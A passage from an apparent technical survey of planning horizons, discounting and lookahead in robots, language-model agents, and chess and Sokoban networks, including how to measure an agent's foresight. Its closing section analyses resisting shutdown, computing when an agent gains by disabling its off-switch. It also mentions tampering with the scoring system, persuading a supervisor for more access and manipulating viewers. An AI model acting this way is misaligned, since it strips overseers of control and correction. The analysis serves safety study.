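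WorldPlanner's plans were 80 to 300 steps long and took under five minutes to compute on average. A second controller follows the plan using a version of the cross-entropy method that weights each elite by its reward. It plans 0.8 seconds of movement, executes 0.4 seconds, and checks the camera again, using 16 samples and 10 rounds each time. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the tree search starts over. The short horizon is enough because the long plan supplies the intermediate targets. But the controller needs a couple of seconds to compute each 0.4 seconds of movement, which is too slow for tasks that can't pause while it computes.

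With its best reward function, WorldPlanner brought the Push-T block within 5 centimetres of its target and close to the right angle from 92% of 100 starting positions. Two methods that imitate human demonstrations succeeded from 70% and 54%. But Khorrambakht and colleagues ran this comparison inside the same world model that WorldPlanner searches, so any model error that made a plan look successful counted in the planner's favour. They also ran plans on the real robot, but show only three starting positions.

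### Planning at two speeds

*Hierarchical planning* divides a distant goal into nearer ones, as Wang and colleagues' subgoal planner did in the previous section. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a slow model predicts the results of long sequences of actions, and a fast model predicts the results of individual actions. The planner searches the slow model for a route to the final goal. It then takes the first state on that route as a subgoal and searches the fast model for actions that reach it.

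If the goal is 100 environment steps away, a single model that predicts 5 steps at a time needs a chain of 20 predictions to reach it. If the planner also has a slow model that predicts 25 steps at a time, it needs a chain of 4 predictions to find the route, then 5 from the 5-step model to reach the first subgoal. The planner can also correct the rest of the route before the robot reaches that part.

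This approach raised success on long tasks by up to 44 percentage points and needed as little as a third of the computation. It worked with three existing world models, on tasks that included moving objects with a robot arm and navigating mazes.

The slow level doesn't have to search. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trains a network on successful demonstrations to predict a series of subgoals spaced one planning horizon apart. The robot then uses the cross-entropy method only to reach the next subgoal. Its operator doesn't need to supply a picture of the final result, but someone has to demonstrate the task first.

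With either method, the designer should space subgoals no further apart than the fast planner can reliably reach. In tests by Yang and colleagues, success was much lower at 50 steps than at 30, so subgoals 50 steps apart would bring back the problem the hierarchy is meant to solve.

*H-JEPA* (2026) goes further and gives each level its own features. The slow levels drop details that change too quickly to predict over long periods and keep those that change slowly. A slow level might leave out the exact angle of a gripper but record which shelf a box is on. The method outperformed single-level planning and used less computation to plan. It also improved plans on recorded videos of real robots, but its developers have not yet tested whether it helps a physical robot that replans as it moves.

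## Setting the horizon for language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by reading and writing text. In each *turn*, it reads the goal and what has happened so far, writes some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a line of code, and then reads the result. A turn may contain hundreds of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time.

The designer has to decide whether a step means a turn or a token. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn gives a discount horizon of 20 turns. If a turn is 500 tokens long, the equivalent discount factor per token is about 0.9999. A discount factor of 0.95 per token would give a horizon of 20 tokens, or about one sentence.

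The word "horizon" also has other meanings in this field. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. The "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled human, not how many steps an agent looks ahead.

### Where the lookahead happens

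A language model can act as the simulator inside a tree search. Given a description of the current state and a proposed action, it generates a description of the next state for the search to use. In RAP, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the same language model proposes the actions and predicts their results, while Monte Carlo tree search selects which sequence of actions to explore.

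A designer can also give the agent a separate world model as a tool. The agent then decides whether to request a prediction, for which action, and how to interpret the result.

Finally, the agent can look ahead in its own written reasoning. Men, Jin and colleagues trained models to do this in a crafting game in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026). Asked to make a star elixir, the model writes that it lacks two ingredients. It works backward from the first until it reaches something it can make from its inventory, then makes it.

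| | Depth | Leaf value | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator in a tree search | Actions between the present state and the leaf | A score for the state reached, if the search uses one | The γ with which the search adds up rewards |
| World model as a tool | Simulated steps that the agent requests | The agent's own judgement of the last predicted state | None when acting |
| Written reasoning | Steps that the agent writes out | A written estimate of the chance of success, if the agent makes one | None when acting |

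Without a tree search, no formula weights later rewards when the agent acts. Any discounting has to come from training.

### Discounting in training

Designers often train these agents with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times and gets a score at the end of each attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every turn in those two gets a credit of about +1.73, and every turn in the other six gets about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.

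If an attempt lasts T turns and earns a single reward R at the end, the discounted return at turn t is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$$

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and rarely explore other values. Every turn then has the same return, however long the attempt. *EPO* (2025), for example, uses γ = 1 in simulated household tasks and science experiments, where all turns share the final result.

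An undiscounted agent has no reason to prefer a success on turn 5 to one on turn 50, but its objective extends only to the end of the episode. If the designer allows 30 turns, a plan that would succeed on turn 31 earns no reward. Consequences after the episode don't count unless the final score reflects them. A coding agent whose code passes the tests gets full reward, even if a hidden fault causes a crash a week later. The turn limit and the timing of the final check therefore largely determine how far ahead the agent's objective extends, as γ does in discounted problems.

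Setting γ = 1 doesn't guarantee foresight, because the agent still has to learn which of its early actions led to the final result.

Some designers do discount later rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does so turn by turn, so that credit reflects the order of events. *GEM* (2025) tested several discount factors in a game where a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With smaller discount factors, the model needed fewer turns and moved towards binary search, which always finds the number within six guesses. *GEM* used an algorithm other than GRPO for this, because GRPO scores each attempt as a whole and doesn't fit a discount that varies by turn. Designers who use GRPO tend to adjust the turn limit instead.

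In longer tasks, the same pressure to finish quickly can hurt performance. *ProCredit* (2026), which gives each turn its own credit, compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 at three model sizes. Removing the discount raised the task-completion score by about 3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 points at 9 billion and 13 points at 35 billion. With γ = 0.95, the two smaller models finished in 9% and 20% fewer turns than the same models trained with GRPO.

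*ProCredit* calls the effect a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, the first turn gets a credit of 0.63 in a successful 10-turn attempt and 0.38 in a successful 20-turn attempt. If all attempts at a task succeed, the shortest one therefore looks best, even if the longer ones took useful precautions. Brevity was the goal in the guessing game, but *ProCredit*'s tests counted success equally at any length, so the discount rewarded brevity that didn't improve the score.

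A designer can also keep the task undiscounted and use a discount only to assign credit. *TRACE* (2026) estimates how much closer each turn brings the agent to the right answer. It credits a turn with the progress made on that turn and over the next few, giving later progress less weight. The undiscounted final result is a separate part of the training signal, so the agent is still trained to reach a good outcome beyond that window.

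### How many steps to simulate

A short lookahead can be enough if it reaches the first sign of a benefit. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated amusement park, where the agent spends 50 days building rides, running shops and hiring staff. The search judged each plan only by predicted money and used no leaf value. With an exact simulator, a horizon of one action missed the benefit of hiring staff, while two actions seemed adequate.

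Suppose a cleaner costs 50 a day, and having a clean park earns an extra 150 a day, starting the day after hiring. An agent that searches one step ahead predicts that hiring will lose 50, so it doesn't hire. If it searches two steps ahead, it predicts a net gain of 50. As in the corridor task, one step would be enough if the leaf value were accurate.

CASSANDRA uses a language model before the search, not during it. The language model writes code for the predictable effects of each action, such as the price of a ride, and helps work out which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Small neural networks then learn the probabilities from recorded play. Predicting one transition took about 11 seconds on average, compared with 222 seconds for WALL-E, a world model that calls a language model for each prediction. If predictions run one at a time, an hour of search allows about 340 with CASSANDRA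 and 16 with WALL-E.

With about an hour of search per action, the CASSANDRA agent had a 50-day survival rate of about 95%, compared with 27% for a tree search that used WALL-E. A version of CASSANDRA that predicted each uncertain quantity separately did almost as well as the full model for 10 days (90%), but its survival rate fell to 29% by day 30, so a 10-day test would have missed most of the difference between the two versions.

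Average prediction error can also hide such differences. In a second simulation, of a coffee shop, four versions of the model predicted the next day about equally well. But the agent ended with an average of 9,951 when it used the full model, and between 988 and 4,853 when it used the others. The full model had learned that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, and the planner needed that link to choose well.

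The best depth can also vary within a task. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how far to look ahead on each turn. If it chooses K steps, it proposes an action and a world model predicts the result in text, and they repeat this for K steps. The agent then reads the imagined sequence and decides what to do. The world model is a second language model, trained on expert demonstrations and on the agent's own attempts.

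Expert demonstrations don't show how far the expert looked ahead, so Liu and colleagues had to construct training labels. For each expert action a\*, they chose the depth k with the highest value of

$$\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat\tau^{(k)}) - \lambda k$$

where τ̂^(k) is the k-step prediction and λ is a charge per imagined step. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 with no lookahead, 0.45 with one step, 0.60 with two and 0.63 with three. With λ = 0.1, the scores are −1.20, −0.90, −0.71 and −0.76, so the label is two steps. The third step helps, but not enough to cover its charge.

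The agent learns from these labels and then trains with reinforcement learning. Its reward includes a penalty for each imagined step and another for each real one. The penalty for real steps encourages the agent to finish quickly even without discounting, but it can also teach the agent to give up. If the penalty is 0.01 per real step and the reward for success is 1, taking 30 more steps is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30%.

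When Liu and colleagues instead fixed the depth for every turn, success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, peaked at three steps and then declined. The world model's predictions became less accurate with each step, as expected from the bound on model error in the section on shortening the horizon. Adaptive depth succeeded more often than any fixed depth and used far fewer tokens than deep fixed lookahead. It also did better than choosing the depth at random, so varying the depth doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

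It is harder to tell how much lookahead contributed to the final score. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method succeeded on 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks. Without the reinforcement learning stage, it succeeded on 71.4%, barely more than the 70.7% for an agent that only imitated experts. Reinforcement learning may have taught the agent when to look ahead, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but it also gave the agent practice that the imitation-only agent lacked. Training a version by reinforcement learning with K fixed at 0 would separate these two effects.

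### Agents that ignore their simulator

Imagine-then-Plan includes a procedure for choosing the depth. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they merely have a simulator available, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. The agents used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and could call a generative world model to see the likely result of an action. The tests included agent tasks and questions about images.

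Some agents called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused about 15% of its predictions. Their results were often inconsistent, and they performed up to 5% worse when the simulator was available or required. Qian and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to how agents decide when to simulate, how to interpret a prediction and how to use it in later reasoning. A preprint of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* also reports that larger or more capable models called the simulator less often, even where simulation would have helped.

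When a fixed procedure calls the simulator, the agent no longer has to decide whether to use it, but other problems remain. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 24 tasks that required several online tools. The first used ReAct, a common design in which the agent acts and responds to real results. The second used a world model to write a whole plan before acting, and the third did the same with Monte Carlo tree search. A separate language model graded the results.

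| | ReAct | Tree search with a language model as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable choice of tools | 41.5% | 59.6% |
| Accurate inputs to the tools | 31.3% | 61.0% |
| Fulfilment of the task | 46.8% | 32.8% |

Tree search led to better tool calls but less complete results. One likely reason is that the planning agents, unlike a ReAct agent, couldn't change course after an unexpected search result, because Ganapavarapu and Patel left out plan revision to save money. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of search with the harm of ignoring real observations. Receding-horizon control, in which the agent replans after each step, would separate the two effects.

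Simulation also used many more tokens. ReAct averaged 49,000 tokens per task, while the combination of search and world model that used the most averaged 302,000. With a stronger language model as the planner, ReAct's tool calls failed less often, but it made about 30 calls per task, compared with 1 to 8 for the agents with a world model. If real calls use few resources and can be undone, trying an action may be better than predicting its result, since a real result contains no model error. This advantage disappears for actions such as sending an email or spending money.

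### Training an agent to look ahead

An agent can learn to write convincing predictions without learning to make accurate ones. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) calls this the format-capability gap. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a short forecast before each action, including the steps it expected to take and its chance of success.

Their training has three stages. In the first, the model reads a very large collection of recorded agent attempts, many with forecasts inserted before some of the actions. A larger language model wrote these forecasts after seeing how the attempt continued, with instructions not to reveal specific answers. In the second stage, the agent learns to write forecasts in a fixed format. In the third, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers, for predicting key words that later appear in the attempt, and for stating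 its confidence accurately. The confidence reward is

$$I - (q - I)^2$$

where q is the stated chance of success and I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. An agent that says 90% gets 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. For a given chance of success, stating that chance exactly earns the most on average.

The stated confidence serves as a leaf value. It is undiscounted because the reward depends on whether the agent eventually succeeds, not on how long it takes.

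Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on seven sets of questions that required searching an encyclopedia. The table gives the average score after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer.

| First training stage | No written forecast | Written forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts only | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| Recorded attempts with forecasts | 45.2% | 49.1% |

Writing forecasts added 0.9 points for the model that had learned only the format, and 3.9 points for the model that had first learned from attempts with forecasts. The extra text from a larger model doesn't seem to explain the gain by itself, because that text didn't help agents that wrote no forecasts. Also rewarding accurate forecasts raised the score to 50.6%. The gain in competition mathematics was smaller, from 28.0% to 29.5%.

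Men and colleagues had more control over what their models knew because they trained them from scratch on an invented crafting game. Tasks took from 1 to 20 steps. One model predicted each action directly, and another first wrote out how ingredients would combine. Writing out the combinations raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on tasks of up to 5 steps, by 39.3 points on tasks of 6 to 8 steps, and by 45.8 points on longer ones.

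Knowing the individual steps wasn't enough to plan a long sequence. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but fewer than 1% of middle-length tasks and none of the long ones. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples still solved only 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the available long examples raised this to 11%, and adding half raised it to 79%. A designer who wants an agent to plan 15 steps ahead should therefore include some complete 15-step tasks in training.

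The quality of those examples also matters. When two-thirds of the reasoning patterns in the training data led to poor decisions, the model never solved a long task in eight attempts. Further training with GRPO on long tasks didn't help, and the average score over all lengths fell from 15.2% to 13.6%. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the group's average, so GRPO provides no training signal, even with γ = 1.

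Men and colleagues got a much higher average, 33.8%, by having a capable teacher model evaluate each token the agent wrote. But the teacher was close to ideal for this game, and a designer may not have a comparable one for a new task.

### Does a strong model need explicit search?

These results may mean that explicit search adds little to a strong language model. Larger models called the simulator less often, and ReAct fulfilled more of the task than any of the planning agents in *MCP-Cosmos*. A strong model's ordinary reasoning may already cover the consequences of an action, so rare use of the simulator isn't evidence of short foresight. Similarly, Hamrick and colleagues had found that a MuZero network trained with search kept most of the benefit when it acted without search.

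Liu and colleagues' results give this reading some support. On ALFWorld, agents that had learned to predict the next state but didn't look ahead when acting succeeded on 82% to 86% of tasks, compared with 85% to 89% for the full lookahead method. With 140 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The gap was much larger on a test of multi-turn tool use, where the full method solved 68% of the solvable tasks and the agents without lookahead solved 44%.

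The other possible explanation is that agents haven't yet learned to use search. Qian and colleagues describe errors in how agents use a simulator, such as misreading its predictions. An agent that misreads 15% of the predictions can do worse with a simulator than without one, even if the predictions are accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that the same forecasting format gave more than four times the benefit after suitable training.

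The second reading has better support for small models, since the training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters or models built for one invented game. A much larger model might not gain as much. It may rarely simulate because doing so sensibly saves computation, or because its training never rewarded simulation, and how often it calls the simulator can't show which explanation is right.

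The exact-simulator test from the section on search depth can help show which applies, with a resettable copy of the real environment as the simulator. The test should compare an agent trained to use the copy with one trained for the same amount without it, giving both the same number of tokens per task. If the agent with the copy does no better, a learned simulator is unlikely to help on that task. If it does better, the designer can replace the copy with the learned model and measure how much of the gain remains at depths of one, two and three steps.

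## Measuring how far ahead an agent looks

An evaluator may not know a finished agent's discount factor γ or search depth, and those settings alone don't determine its foresight. The evaluator can measure how the agent's choices respond to delay, change its settings or environment and observe the effect, or look inside its network for representations of future actions.

### Delaying a reward step by step

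In a *delay test*, the agent chooses between a small reward now and a larger one after n steps. The evaluator raises n until the agent switches to the small reward. In a second version, the agent can accept or decline an immediate reward that is followed by a penalty, and the evaluator increases the penalty's delay until the agent accepts. With γ = 0.95, an agent should accept a reward of 1 followed by a penalty of 5 once the penalty is at least 32 steps away.

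A single switching point can't show whether discounting or a short search limits the agent. The evaluator can tell which by also varying the size of the later reward. The table gives the smallest later reward that would make each of three agents give up an immediate reward of 1.

| Delay (steps) | Exponential discounting, γ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.1 | γ = 0.95, but a 25-step search with no leaf value |
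|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 7.8 | 5 | no reward is enough |
| 80 | 61 | 9 | no reward is enough |

Under exponential discounting, each extra step multiplies the required reward by the same factor, so the evaluator can calculate γ. A required reward of 7.8 at 40 steps implies γ = 7.8^(−1/40), or about 0.95. Under hyperbolic discounting, each extra step adds the same amount. The agent with the short search matches the first column until the reward is beyond its search depth, after which no reward is large enough to change its choice.

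Other features of a task can look like discounting. In one set of experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban, described below, each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and finishing a level earns a reward of 10. With that penalty, an agent with γ = 1 would prefer an immediate reward of 1 to a reward of 10 that is more than 90 steps away. An evaluator who didn't know about the penalty would conclude that the agent discounts the future. A risk that the task ends early has a similar effect. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake, so the added steps should be ones where nothing can go wrong.

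### Two agents that agree until the world changes

A delay test measures how distant a consequence can be and still affect an agent's choices, but not how it affects them. Suppose two agents with γ = 0.95 face the corridor task from the first section, with a reward of 1 at the junction and 10 at the end of the corridor. A sign at the junction gives the corridor's length and the reward at its end. One agent, the planner, searches up to 60 steps ahead in an accurate model. The other, the habit agent, doesn't search, but it has learned which lengths are worth entering from thousands of corridors that all had a reward of 10 at the end.

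Both agents enter corridors of up to 44 steps and refuse longer ones. The evaluator then cuts the reward at the end of the corridor to 3, updates the sign, and corrects the planner's model. Entering is now worthwhile only if the corridor is at most 21 steps long.

| Corridor length | Both agents, reward of 10 | Planner, reward of 3 | Habit agent, reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | enter | enter | enter |
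| 20 | enter | enter | enter |
| 30 | enter | refuse | enter |
| 40 | enter | refuse | enter |
| 50 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The two agents behave differently only at lengths from 22 to 44 steps, so a test with just a few lengths would miss the difference if they all fell outside that range. The first choice after the change is the most informative because the habit agent has not yet had time to learn from the smaller rewards.

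Either agent can give a misleading result. A planner whose model still contains the old reward would behave like the habit agent. If the habit agent had trained with rewards of many sizes, it might have learned a general rule that covers a reward of 3, and would then pass the test without predicting anything. The change should therefore be unlike anything in the agent's training, which is hard to guarantee for a language model trained on much of the public internet.

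### Where more lookahead stops changing the result

An evaluator who can change the agent's settings can lengthen its planning horizon until the results level off. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) define this saturation point for a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The battery's controller uses receding-horizon control with a window of H hours. If P(H) is the profit when the controller knows all future prices exactly, the *effective planning horizon* is

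$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{H : P(H) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,P_{\max}\}$$

where P_max is the highest profit at any window length and ε is a small tolerance. A second sweep uses price forecasts that become less accurate further ahead. The window with the highest profit in that sweep is the *optimal planning horizon*.

Suppose the two sweeps gave these profits:

| Window | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours |
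|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prices | 40 | 71 | 94 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Forecasts | 38 | 65 | 78 | 74 | 70 |

With ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 18 hours and the optimal horizon is 12. The controller could use the additional 6 hours of foresight if its forecasts were better. Larger forecast errors consistently shortened the optimal horizon across the battery types in the study.

The saturation point depends on the task as well as the agent. A lithium-ion battery can charge and discharge quickly, so prices a day away seldom affect what it should do now. Flow batteries and hydrogen storage work more slowly and benefit from longer windows. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why many industry studies find that the window's length hardly matters and use a round figure such as 24 hours. A controller whose performance levels off at a 6-hour window with a fast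 battery might benefit from a 48-hour window with a slow one.

For other agents, the evaluator can vary the search depth, the number of simulations or γ, one at a time. It helps to record the chosen actions as well as the score, because an agent can switch between equally good plans without changing its score. The sweep should also continue well past the first plateau. In the second section's example of alternating rewards, the preferred plan kept changing for hundreds of steps at γ = 0.99. Sweeping γ also requires retraining the value function at each setting.

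The evaluator can also switch search off to measure how well the policy performs without it, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with tree search, has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it plays without search. This test measures the network's skill, but does not show whether that skill comes from looking ahead or from recognising patterns.

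### Inferring depth from moves alone

Psychologists can't switch off search in a person, so they infer planning depth from the moves people make. In the best-known example, published in *Nature* in 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues found that planning depth increases with expertise. Their players tried to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is simple to learn but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used it to study patients with brain injuries.

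The researchers fitted a computer model that searches a tree of possible moves, with a parameter that controls when the search stops. Fitting means finding the settings that make the player's real moves most probable. Suppose a player makes three moves. A depth-2 planner gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.04. A depth-4 planner gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.12. The moves are three times as probable under the deeper planner.

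*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses these results to build a model of expert play. The model expands the search tree 636 times, which is the average value fitted to the human players and corresponds to a depth of about five moves.

People may also plan only as far as a problem requires. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's choices, up to the first time they backtracked, with those of simulated planners of depths 1 to 8 on problems where the player collects gems. In every group of problems, people best matched the planner with the minimum depth needed to solve those problems. A test made of easy problems would therefore underestimate how far people can plan.

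The inferred depth also depends on the value function the researchers assume. A player who recognises a strong pattern immediately may choose the same move as one who looks five moves ahead and judges the final position crudely. Researchers can check the assumed model by comparing it with a more flexible one. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* used neural networks, trained on a very large set of human moves, to estimate how well any model could predict those moves. If a planning model predicts much less accurately than that estimate, it is missing some regularity in how people choose moves.

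An evaluator can use the same method on an artificial agent whose code and network are unavailable. It is best to fit each depth with several value functions to check whether the best-fitting depth changes with the value function. If it does, the moves alone can't determine how far the agent searches.

### Signs of future moves in a chess network

An evaluator with access to the network can look inside it for representations of future actions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its tree search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a smaller one did not. They counted a move by either player as one move, so the third move is the player's own next turn.

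One of their methods was *activation patching*. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, for example one with a piece added. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the second run into the first. If this changed the chosen move, the square held information that the network needed.

The square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Copying that square's values in one of the later layers lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would reduce 50% only to about 37%.

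The network seems to pass this information back to its current decision. Jenner and colleagues found a connection that often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

They also trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. It identified the landing square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This control matters because a probe can sometimes compute the answer itself, even if the network hasn't computed it.

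*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves. Its accuracy for the seventh was low, though still higher than with a random network, so the evidence for look-ahead at that distance is weak. Both players' moves are counted, so "seven moves ahead" means the player's fourth turn, including the one it is about to take.

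Cruz also tested the network on 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where it gave each line a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if the network considers both lines. Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line at a time.

Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) computed the move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, compared with 23,601 puzzles under the same filters where the final output was correct. In nearly half of the puzzles the network got wrong this way, the right move led to checkmate.

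The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the puzzles it failed. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But the network's last layers tended to favour safe moves over sacrifices. When the researchers adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had solved before.

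Counting solved puzzles would therefore underestimate how far ahead this network computes. Probing it would overestimate its foresight, which the first section defined by what the agent does. The hidden ability still matters because a small change to the agent can make the agent use it. In Leela's case, enough tree search also recovers the lost solutions.

### Reading and editing plans in Sokoban

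In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained an agent to play it without giving the agent a world model. The agent's network keeps a grid of internal numbers that matches the board, and updates these numbers several times before each action. The agent solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

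In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside such an agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, their probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and other probes did the same for the agent's movements. Probes that used the network's activations for a single square did far better than probes that used the board itself.

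Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on these plans by editing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activations to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size worked at most 34% of the time on average.

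In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the network changed a box's direction as intended 49% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked.

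Their probe for the agent's own path scored 72% on a measure that combines missed and false predictions, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the agent uses the information for its next action. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later provided part of the explanation. The agent's planned path affects its actions only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the earlier tests had included both situations.

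The 2025 study found the plans without probes. The network has 96 *channels*, each of which stores one number for every square. In 59 of them, high numbers trace the future path of a box or the agent. Erasing the memory of these 59 channels at each step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

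Taufeeque and colleagues also found how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another path can replace it. These weights describe how each action changes a position, so the network has learned part of a world model without having one built in.

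In the 2024 study, a version of the agent adapted for larger boards solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, regardless of thinking time. In the 2025 study, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent make longer plans and solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. The network's ability to keep a long path stable seems to have limited its foresight. Varying only γ or thinking time might not have revealed this.

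### Planning or a learned habit

A trained agent's skill could still come from habits that happen to suit distant goals. One way to test this is to give the agent extra time to think, because repeating a fixed response doesn't improve it. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues showed the Sokoban agent the same board for six extra steps before it could move. Its success rate rose by 4.7%, and the extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. The plan the probe read from the network also became longer and more accurate. On levels the agent solved only with the extra steps, its attempts without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

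The agent also sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these loops, its plan scored 51% for accuracy, compared with 68% at similar points elsewhere. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early loops, which suggests that most of these loops gave it time to finish its plan.

Bush and colleagues also give selected examples, without a success rate, of the agent adapting its internal plans when walls appear or disappear during a level, and forming plans on boards with more boxes than it had trained on. Together with the edits and the effect of thinking time, these examples make it unlikely that habit alone explains the agent's behavior in Sokoban.

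An agent can plan in this sense without comparing several complete plans the way a search does. Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal scores for competing plans, and the thinking time the agent needed for a level didn't match the work a standard search algorithm does on it. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent improves its plan by learned rules of thumb instead of searching. An evaluator who looked only for a search tree would have missed the agent's foresight.

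The chess evidence is less conclusive. Cruz says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. If it found good lines under the new rules without further training, pattern matching would be a less plausible explanation. A network that failed might still be planning with the old rules, because its knowledge of how the pieces move is stored in its weights, where it is harder to correct than the planner's model in the corridor.

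## What a longer horizon implies for strategic behaviour

An evaluator who has measured how far ahead an agent looks must still judge what the agent might do with that foresight. Some actions reduce reward now but increase it much later, so an agent takes them only if it gives later rewards enough weight. Many of these actions are useful, such as servicing a machine before it breaks. Others, such as tampering with the system that scores the agent, are why some researchers want to limit how far ahead advanced AI systems can plan.

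### Actions that pay off only later

A sacrifice gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, as in the corridor task. An investment costs c once and returns b at every later step, so it is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma} > c$$

For a cost of 20 and a return of 1 per step, γ has to exceed about 0.952.

An agent may gather information now to make better decisions later. A test that reduces immediate reward by 5 and increases the reward from every later decision by 0.1 is worthwhile when γ is above 0.980. An agent may also give up some reward to keep its options open, as when a delivery robot stays near its charger because it doesn't know how long the next job will be. It can also change other people's behaviour or its own future situation. A recommender might show videos that make viewers easier to please next month, and an assistant might persuade its supervisor to give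 it more access.

The same arithmetic applies to resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, its supervisors have a 1% chance of switching it off after each step, and it can disable the switch for a one-time penalty of 10. Disabling the switch raises its expected return, before the penalty, from 1/(1 − 0.99γ) to 1/(1 − γ). The gain is about 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, and it exceeds the penalty once γ is above about 0.973.

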